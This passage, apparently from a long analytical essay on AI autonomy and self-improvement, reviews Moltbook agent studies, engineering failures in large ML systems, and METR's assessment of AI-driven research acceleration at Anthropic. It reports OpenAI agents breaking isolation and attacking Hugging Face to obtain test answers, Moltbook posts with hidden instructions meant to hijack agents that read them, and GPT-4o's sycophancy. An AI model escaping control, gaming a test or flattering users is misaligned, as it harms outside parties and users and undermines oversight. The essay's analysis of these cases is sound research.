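Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li then looked for the earliest posts on six themes that had attracted wide attention, including machine consciousness and Crustafarianism. None of these posts came from a clearly autonomous agent. Another theme, agents' affectionate talk of "my human", echoed wording in the site's instructions.

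The 15.3% figure is probably too low for the share of agents that ran without human help. An unaided agent that checks the site every four hours and posts with probability p each time has a coefficient of √(1 − p), which falls below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. An agent that posts less often would be classed as ambiguous. Irregular timing also can't show whether the agent or a human chose the words.

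Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But Li's account is inconsistent, saying in one place that human-operated agents returned first and in another that scheduled agents did. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, which might mean that their human authors had lost interest, or only that such posts had gone out of fashion.

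The evidence of deliberate manipulation is stronger. Four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on one day. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Measurements of Moltbook's "culture" that week would therefore largely have reflected a spam campaign.

Other researchers asked whether the agents behaved like a society, and their answers depended on what they measured. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers over 4 million posts and finds many of the statistical regularities of human forums. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that a tenth of the posts received nearly 97% of the upvotes, an even more unequal split than in human communities. But a feed that shows popular posts to more readers can produce such inequality even if the agents don't behave like a society.

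The agents had little back-and-forth conversation. Li found that about 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Only about 1% of connections between agents were mutual, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) says that much of the interaction may be a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online.

*MoltNet* (2026) gives the best case for real social influence. Over a month, 148,000 agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the habits of particular communities and drifted from the personalities their owners had given them. However, an owner who sees a post do well may tell the agent to write more, so the increase in posting doesn't prove that the agents themselves responded to upvotes.

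*Form Without Function* (2026) uses changes to the site's instructions to separate their effects from those of the models. Strict rules changed agents' behaviour overnight, including how much they posted and how often they voted, while gentle advice had little effect. The agents' flattering tone and similar vocabulary stayed the same throughout, which suggests that these came from the models. People could control the amount of activity quite easily, but they would have needed different models to change its tone and vocabulary.

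Moltbook was still risky, since an agent that only imitates a plot can do the same damage as one that intends it. According to Kahn, about 2.6% of posts in one analysis contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agents that read them, and many agents could act on their owners' computers.

### Autonomy and frequency

The negotiators and the naming-game agents had operational autonomy within short tasks that people had designed. They found methods that nobody had specified, but their goal was to score points in a game. On Moltbook, an unknown share of accounts had operational autonomy. The shutdown is evidence that the agents there weren't self-sufficient, because they couldn't return until people reconnected them.

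The conversations between copies of Claude are the best place to look for goal autonomy, since nobody had assigned a goal. Anthropic found "a lack of directedness" in them. Some pairs invented a small project but dropped it within a few turns, then drifted into repetition or attempts to say goodbye. A conversation can settle into a stable pattern without either model aiming for it.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated coordinated with one another. Some attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, in what Fortune (2026) described as an autonomous hack. This is strong evidence of operational autonomy and of a failure of control. It is weaker evidence of goal autonomy, because the attackers were trying to get the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. The case fits Wiener's warning about badly stated purposes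 better than it fits the idea of a machine with its own goals.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the attack the first publicly known case of its kind. One case shows that such an attack can happen, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many comparable groups of agents had run without incident, and how many incidents companies had missed or kept quiet. The 1,200 agents influenced one another, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones.

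Publicity also distorts the picture in the other direction. Screenshots made hostility to humanity look typical of Moltbook, but it appeared in fewer than one post in 200, even before the shutdown. Anthropic's self-conversations give a better idea of frequency because the company counted all 200 for each model, including the dull ones. But those rates apply only to copies of Claude without a task, which is an unusual way to use them.

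## Engineering records of large learning systems

The third step of the claim is that a self-improving system becomes too complex, and changes too quickly, for people to follow. Experiments are a poor test of this because researchers keep them simple enough to understand. Companies run more complex systems for hundreds of millions of people, and engineers who maintain them have published accounts of what goes wrong.

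### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google published the founding account, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, in 2015. They borrowed the programmers' term "technical debt", which means the extra work that building something quickly causes later. They argued that learning systems build up more of this debt than ordinary software does, and that it is harder to find because much of it lies in the connections between parts.

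Programmers usually divide a program so that someone can repair one part without changing the others. The inputs of a learned model are harder to separate, because training sets the weight of each input based on all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a weather model learns from a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. Training corrects for the error by lowering the forecasts two degrees. When a technician repairs the thermometer, the forecasts become two degrees too low. If a power company has been feeding those forecasts into its own model of electricity demand, that model's predictions become less accurate too, and the forecasters may not know the company's model exists.

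Sculley and colleagues estimate that machine learning may account for at most 5% of the code in a mature system. Much of the rest moves data into and out of the model, and code from old experiments can remain there long after anyone uses it. They cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. So someone who understood every weight in a model could still fail to predict what the whole system would do.

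A live system can also shape the data from which it later learns. Suppose a news site has two articles, and 10% of readers who see article A click on it, compared with 11% for article B. To estimate these rates, the site's model first shows each article to 100 readers. By luck, A gets 12 clicks and B gets 8, so the model shows everyone A from then on. After another 100,000 readers, its estimate for A has settled near 10%, but this is still above its 8% estimate for B, so it never shows B again. Sculley and colleagues recommend checking whether a model's predictions match what happens, but that check would find nothing wrong here because the prediction for A is accurate.

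Adding some randomness fixes this. If the site shows B to 5,000 of those 100,000 readers, chosen at random, B gets about 550 more clicks. The model's estimate of B's click rate rises to about 10.9%, and the model switches to the better article. Engineers can break such a loop fairly easily once they know it is there.

Hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world, are harder to find. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies with separate models for predicting share prices. A bug in one model changes what its owner buys, which may change what the other company buys, and neither company can find the whole loop in its own code. Sculley and colleagues recommend limits on how much a system may do before it sets off an alarm, and automatic responses because people may react too slowly.

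### Accidents without a single cause

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already described a similar problem in nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in technologies that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that the system has so little slack that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

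When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults can combine into a disaster that its operators have no time to work out. A row of dominoes lacks the complexity because its fall is easy to predict, and a university lacks the tight coupling because a cancelled lecture can wait until next week. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) finds both properties in companies that build AI into their routine work, where a model's output can pass quickly through automated steps into a decision that is hard to reverse.

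Yet some complex organisations have been remarkably safe. Researchers who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers credited technical expertise, close attention to small problems and a willingness to let front-line workers get round foolish rules. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both sides of this debate misjudged the systems. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited contact between sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

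Perrow's classification also predicts accidents badly. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and commercial aircraft rarely crash. He put manufacturing among the linear, loosely coupled systems, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents.

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling increase risk, but point out that engineers usually choose how much of each to build in. They often accept more of both because simple, loosely coupled designs tend to be less efficient. Growth alone therefore doesn't make an AI system unmanageable. A company could keep the system's parts separate and leave time for corrections, but it would lose speed, and its competitors might not take the same precautions.

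Adding backups doesn't always help. NASA relied on a backup rubber seal, or O-ring, in the space shuttle Challenger, but the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail too. Confidence in the backup also contributed to the decision to launch. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this tradition of safety engineering to AI, recommends looking for dangerous states of the whole system, then redesigning the system to rule them out or adding controls that return it to normal.

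### The crash of 6 May 2010

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes a risk that language models may fail together even if each is safe alone. The 2010 stock-market crash is a simple case of this risk. US share prices plunged on 6 May and largely recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length the official report by staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

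At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini's value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The seller's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

This rule is flawed because volume can rise without any new demand. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 4,500 in the next. If other traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, it tries to sell 9,000, although no new buyer has arrived. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts sold early on. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

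The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. At 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped all E-mini trades for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, and an auction set the reopening price. When trading resumed, the E-mini stabilised and soon began to recover.

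Some individual shares and funds connected to the E-mini kept falling after the pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

The crash had "no one culprit", as CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart*. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), played down the large sale, which was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. But the sale was far larger than intermediaries were willing to hold. Their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts in those four days, less than a twelfth of the planned sale.

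The market was briefly out of control, but it had no aim of its own. The fund's program did what its owner had asked, much like Wiener's bottle factory. No one had to understand the crash to stop the E-mini's fall. The pause took five seconds, whereas the regulators released their main findings only on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The safeguard's designers only had to decide in advance how large a price move to allow. Protecting hundreds of linked markets at once is harder.

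### Keeping a training run going

Large training runs are an extreme case of tight coupling. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs) working in sync. A single failed GPU could force the whole job to restart, and a slow one could delay thousands of others.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Engineers had planned 47 of them. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The individual parts were fairly reliable, but the system had 16,000 GPUs. At this rate, one GPU with its share of the surrounding equipment would average more than five years between interruptions.

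Meta's training run needed significant manual intervention only three times, because automation handled everything else. More than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. Meta saw few sudden rises in the loss and never had to intervene to correct unstable training.

Failures also rose more slowly than the number of GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs. At the same failure rate per GPU, a job the size of Llama 3 would fail every half hour. The comparison is rough because the equipment may have differed, but it suggests that engineering can offset much of the added risk.

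Teams differ in how much of this work they automate. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of much smaller models, says that someone had to submit a new job by hand after every error, and that the cluster's scheduling software could easily have reduced this work. How much a training run depends on people may therefore reflect how much effort its engineers have put into automation.

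### When the answers get worse

Faults that make a model's answers worse can be harder to notice than a crashed training job. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude models kept answering, but the quality of some answers fell. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic, traces the decline to three overlapping faults. One sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

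In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next token. The following August, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the remaining fault, a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. Whether this bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

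Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, several weeks after the first complaints. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and users' reports seemed contradictory because each fault affected different people in different ways. By mid-September, engineers had corrected the faults or reversed the changes on the company's own platforms.

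Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026, in which three separate changes to its coding agent together looked like a general decline. One change was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it clear that reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent lost its record of why it was doing things. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed over a week to confirm the cause.

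These faults lay in the software around the models, but a model can also learn a fault from user feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that its responses validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company had given too much weight to immediate "thumbs up" ratings in training.

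This is a feedback loop like the one in the news-site example, because people rated the model's answers and their ratings shaped a later version. An answer that flatters a user may earn a high rating even if it is bad advice. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after only three days, but a fault could reach a great many people in that time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users. The company could restore an earlier version without first working out which weights had caused the flattery.

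Some failures in 2026 fit Perrow's account closely. On 23 July, a supplier's network maintenance went wrong and disrupted ChatGPT. Service had begun to recover when the supplier's automatic protection against attacks caused a second wave of disruption, according to OpenAI (2026). In another incident, OpenAI found that a software update had removed a setting needed to route requests. Programs retried their failed requests, which temporarily increased traffic. On 4 March, an internal scheduler ran a large batch of waiting tasks at once, which reduced the capacity available for running models (OpenAI, 2026).

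The 4 March disruption lasted about 30 minutes and the one on 23 July lasted less than seven hours. But companies can only publish accounts of faults they have found, so these cases probably make complex systems look easier to diagnose than they are.

### Who does the repairs

Some people conclude from this kind of trouble that AI is too complex to oversee, because if skilled engineers need weeks to discover why a chatbot has got worse, they have little hope of following a system that rewrites itself every day. Others conclude that this complexity keeps AI dependent on people, because a system that breaks every few hours would soon stop without its engineers.

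The first conclusion is right about prediction and diagnosis. Anthropic's engineers didn't foresee the faults and were slow to find them, but they could still correct the faults, often by undoing a recent change. Undoing a change becomes harder when later ones depend on it, as the forgotten purpose of the December workaround shows. A system that constantly revised itself would need something like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive for this method to keep working.

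The second conclusion was already doubtful in 2024, when ordinary automation handled nearly all the interruptions to Llama 3's training. By 2026, AI was also doing repairs that required investigation. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company says it would normally take two to three days.

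In April 2026, Claude also produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company chose which successes to describe and gave no count of failed attempts, and a person oversaw the work in both cases. Even so, the two cases are enough to refute the idea that only people can maintain such systems.

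AI is less reliable at catching faults before they cause trouble. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of them. That is a useful safeguard, especially since experienced engineers had missed those bugs. Automated review also missed the bug that made the coding agent forgetful. When engineers later repeated the review with all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 didn't. One bug is little evidence of a trend, but it suggests that automated review may catch more faults as models improve.

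Such maintenance could make oversight better or worse. People can correct a system sooner if AI finds the fault in two hours instead of two days, but they also have more changes to check. Those 800 fixes were one month's output from one project, and at 15 minutes each, a reviewer would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to check them. Anthropic says that human code review is already a bottleneck. One employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". A company in this position can slow down, check less or let AI do more of the checking. Either of the last two would bring it closer to Conitzer's reviewers, who approve what they no longer understand.

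### Chips, power and supply chains

Even perfect software maintenance would leave AI dependent on hardware. GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training, or about 246 in 54 days. If each had required a new GPU, Meta would have needed to replace about a tenth of the GPUs in use each year. The true figure was probably lower, since restarting a job can clear some faults. But automation can only move work to spare equipment, and someone has to make and install the spares.

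The run also depended on electricity and cooling. When all the GPUs paused or resumed together, the data centre's power use could change almost instantly by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid. Midday heat changed training speed by 1% to 2%.

Anthropic lists chip production, the expansion of power grids and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits on AI, and also mentions a possible sudden loss of computing power or electricity. The company thinks capable robots might quickly follow self-improving AI, which would reduce the need for human labour. That is a forecast, and none of the repairs described here involved AI replacing or making a part. Present systems are far from passing Cotra's test of self-sufficiency, which is whether AI could carry on if all humans died.

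Large learning systems need electricity and hardware, which gives people some control over them. How much control depends on what people can withhold and how soon the loss takes effect. Cutting the electricity stops a data centre at once, unless it has backup power. Refusing to supply new chips works much more slowly, since existing ones can keep running for years.

People must also be willing to switch a system off. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that OpenAI's services had 900 million weekly users by July 2026. Switching off a system on that scale would be costly, and a government or company might wait until it was sure of the danger. If copies of the system were running in other data centres, people would also have to find those before they could cut the power.

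## Observation of AI research inside AI companies

AI companies now use their models to do much of the programming that goes into new models, and a growing share of the experiments. Claude, for example, helps build later models when it tracks down faults in Anthropic's training jobs. Outsiders rarely see this work, and they learn about it mostly from figures the companies choose to publish and from a few evaluators the companies have let in.

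### What Anthropic has measured

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, partly because other automated tools produced some of the remaining code.

The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, suggests two reasons: AI may use more lines to do the same job, and people now produce programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as one that charts how a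 project's tasks depend on one another.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research exercise. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

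This is a fair comparison between models because they all start from the same code. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient that code was, and companies have usually already put a lot of work into optimizing their real training code. AlphaEvolve's faster routine, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

Running an experiment well is also easier than deciding which one to run. To test this judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It rated the model's idea better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in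 April 2026.

These moments favour the models because Anthropic picked ones where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers made two strong moves for every weak one, a model that won 64% of the time against weak moves and 20% against strong ones would win about 35% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure, though with 129 cases, several points of it could be due to chance.

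Anthropic's most ambitious example is a project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score has a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Researchers measure success by

share of gap recovered = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the humans would have reached about 65 and the agents about 79. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two humans, but the computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

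The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The problem suited AI unusually well, since the agents could tell from a score whether each idea had worked. It also had a known upper limit on performance, which few research questions have.

A company could do very well on all these measures without its models improving any faster, because an engineer who produces eight times as much code may still spend the week waiting for a training run to finish.

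### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the pace of improvement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a small team at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

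The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they rose about 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Including unreleased models affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR included more internal models. These models make it harder to believe that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, which someone could still argue from the public models alone.

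The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. To put easy and hard tests on one scale, METR also had to assume how difficulty varies among tasks. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, METR suggested, Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 is a poor guide to Anthropic's own pace. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change.

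Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction is important because progress on questions without a checkable answer may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI found acceleration on three public measures, but these mainly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and therefore train models more easily.

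Even a true doubling wouldn't show that AI had caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached about 1.2 without AI. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

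Anthropic had reached a similar view of its earlier progress. In a statement quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. It had interviewed the people responsible, who had received little help from the weaker models then available. People therefore did most of the work behind the model that performed so well in Anthropic's research exercises, though that changed within months if METR is right about the cause.

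Readers can't check METR's reasoning on this point. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis behind that finding is also missing.

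Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is sensible if Anthropic wants to slow the race between developers, but the redactions could also protect its competitive position. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed two pressures on its independence: one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR could lose future access if it criticised the redactions.

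### A threshold met on expectation

The estimate mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for acceleration caused by AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, describes the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). It is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs.

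In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR thought that a small staff survey was weak evidence, and that the argument didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's next risk report, in August, said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. But the private version, which METR read, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall," according to Brinsa. METR calculated from the figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording is accurate for that figure, but "about twice" would have been more informative.

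In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold provides little early warning if the company reports that a model has crossed it only after an outside evaluator has reached that conclusion.

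Anthropic first told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A few days before that filing, Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

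Part of this disagreement comes from the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that fastest rate was 20% above METR's average, a 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.6-fold, and Anthropic could reasonably say it expected a doubling but hadn't yet seen one.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

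By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

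A few weeks later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. He used the term loosely to mean AI that helps build its successors. In that sense, his remark and the October report could both be right. AI may do much of the work while progress continues at its old pace, especially if each improvement takes more effort than the last. Or the lab may have started to speed up after October.

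OpenAI's account is closer to Anthropic's. Mowshowitz writes that METR's findings are consistent with what both companies have been saying about their research. But METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it can't confirm what OpenAI says about itself.

The companies may really differ in how much AI helps them. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* offers an outsider's guess that Anthropic has better models for this work than OpenAI or Google DeepMind and is better organised to use them, though newer models may have changed this. The post also gives a speed-up of 1.6 for engineering but only about 1.15 overall. On those figures, engineers would notice a large change in their own work, but a graph of the company's progress would look almost the same.

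Some of the difference could also come from measurement. Each company uses its own index and compares itself with its own past, so a company that had a slow year will appear to accelerate more when it recovers. The companies also have a stake in the result. A large speed-up may impress investors, but it can trigger a company's own safety rules and attract regulators.

### Surveys and trials

Companies often ask their staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes the company for leaving out basic information, such as how long people had spent on their answers. In October,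 staff voted with emoji in informal polls, and their average estimate of the best internal model's effect was about 12 times. METR treated that as very loose evidence.

Even an accurate report of how much AI speeds up someone's work can overstate how much more they accomplish. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, but the dashboard may make little difference to the project.

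METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains before. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. Another weakness of the survey is that only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

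The best reason to distrust self-reports of productivity comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but people may still be just as bad at judging their own productivity.

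METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) describes 57 participants and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% among participants from the first trial and by 4% among new recruits. Neither result was clearly different from zero, and METR believes both underestimate the time saved. Some programmers declined to join, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

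Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI reduces three of them to an hour each and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 27 of the 100 hours. If the programmer withholds those three tasks from the trial, METR will find no saving.

Lower pay probably discouraged some people too, and participants who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. There is not yet a good experimental estimate of how much current AI speeds up a programmer, let alone a researcher at Anthropic.

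### Time horizons

METR measures how much AI helps people and also what AI can do without them. To measure what models can do alone, it times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would take about 17 months to grow from one hour to 27, which roughly fits the dates. METR needed the harder tasks because models such as Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, were already near the limit of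 what the earlier set could measure.

A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours of work. It doesn't mean that someone can safely leave the model alone for that long. For work where mistakes have serious consequences, a company would care more about the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. According to METR (2026), this is hard to measure because it would take about 300 very varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

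METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A model with a horizon of three months on self-contained tasks might still be unable to do three months of a researcher's job. Despite these limits, time horizons are better evidence about operational autonomy than a count of merged code, because they measure whether the model can finish the work unaided.

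### Who chooses the goals

AI systems' operational autonomy has clearly grown inside these companies. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In the supervision project, agents designed every experiment. But METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, and researchers described only "signs of life" that this might come soon.

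People still decide which problems matter and when to abandon an approach. An obvious objection to all of Anthropic's figures is that these decisions are the important part of research. Anthropic replies that great ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each person could direct far more research than before.

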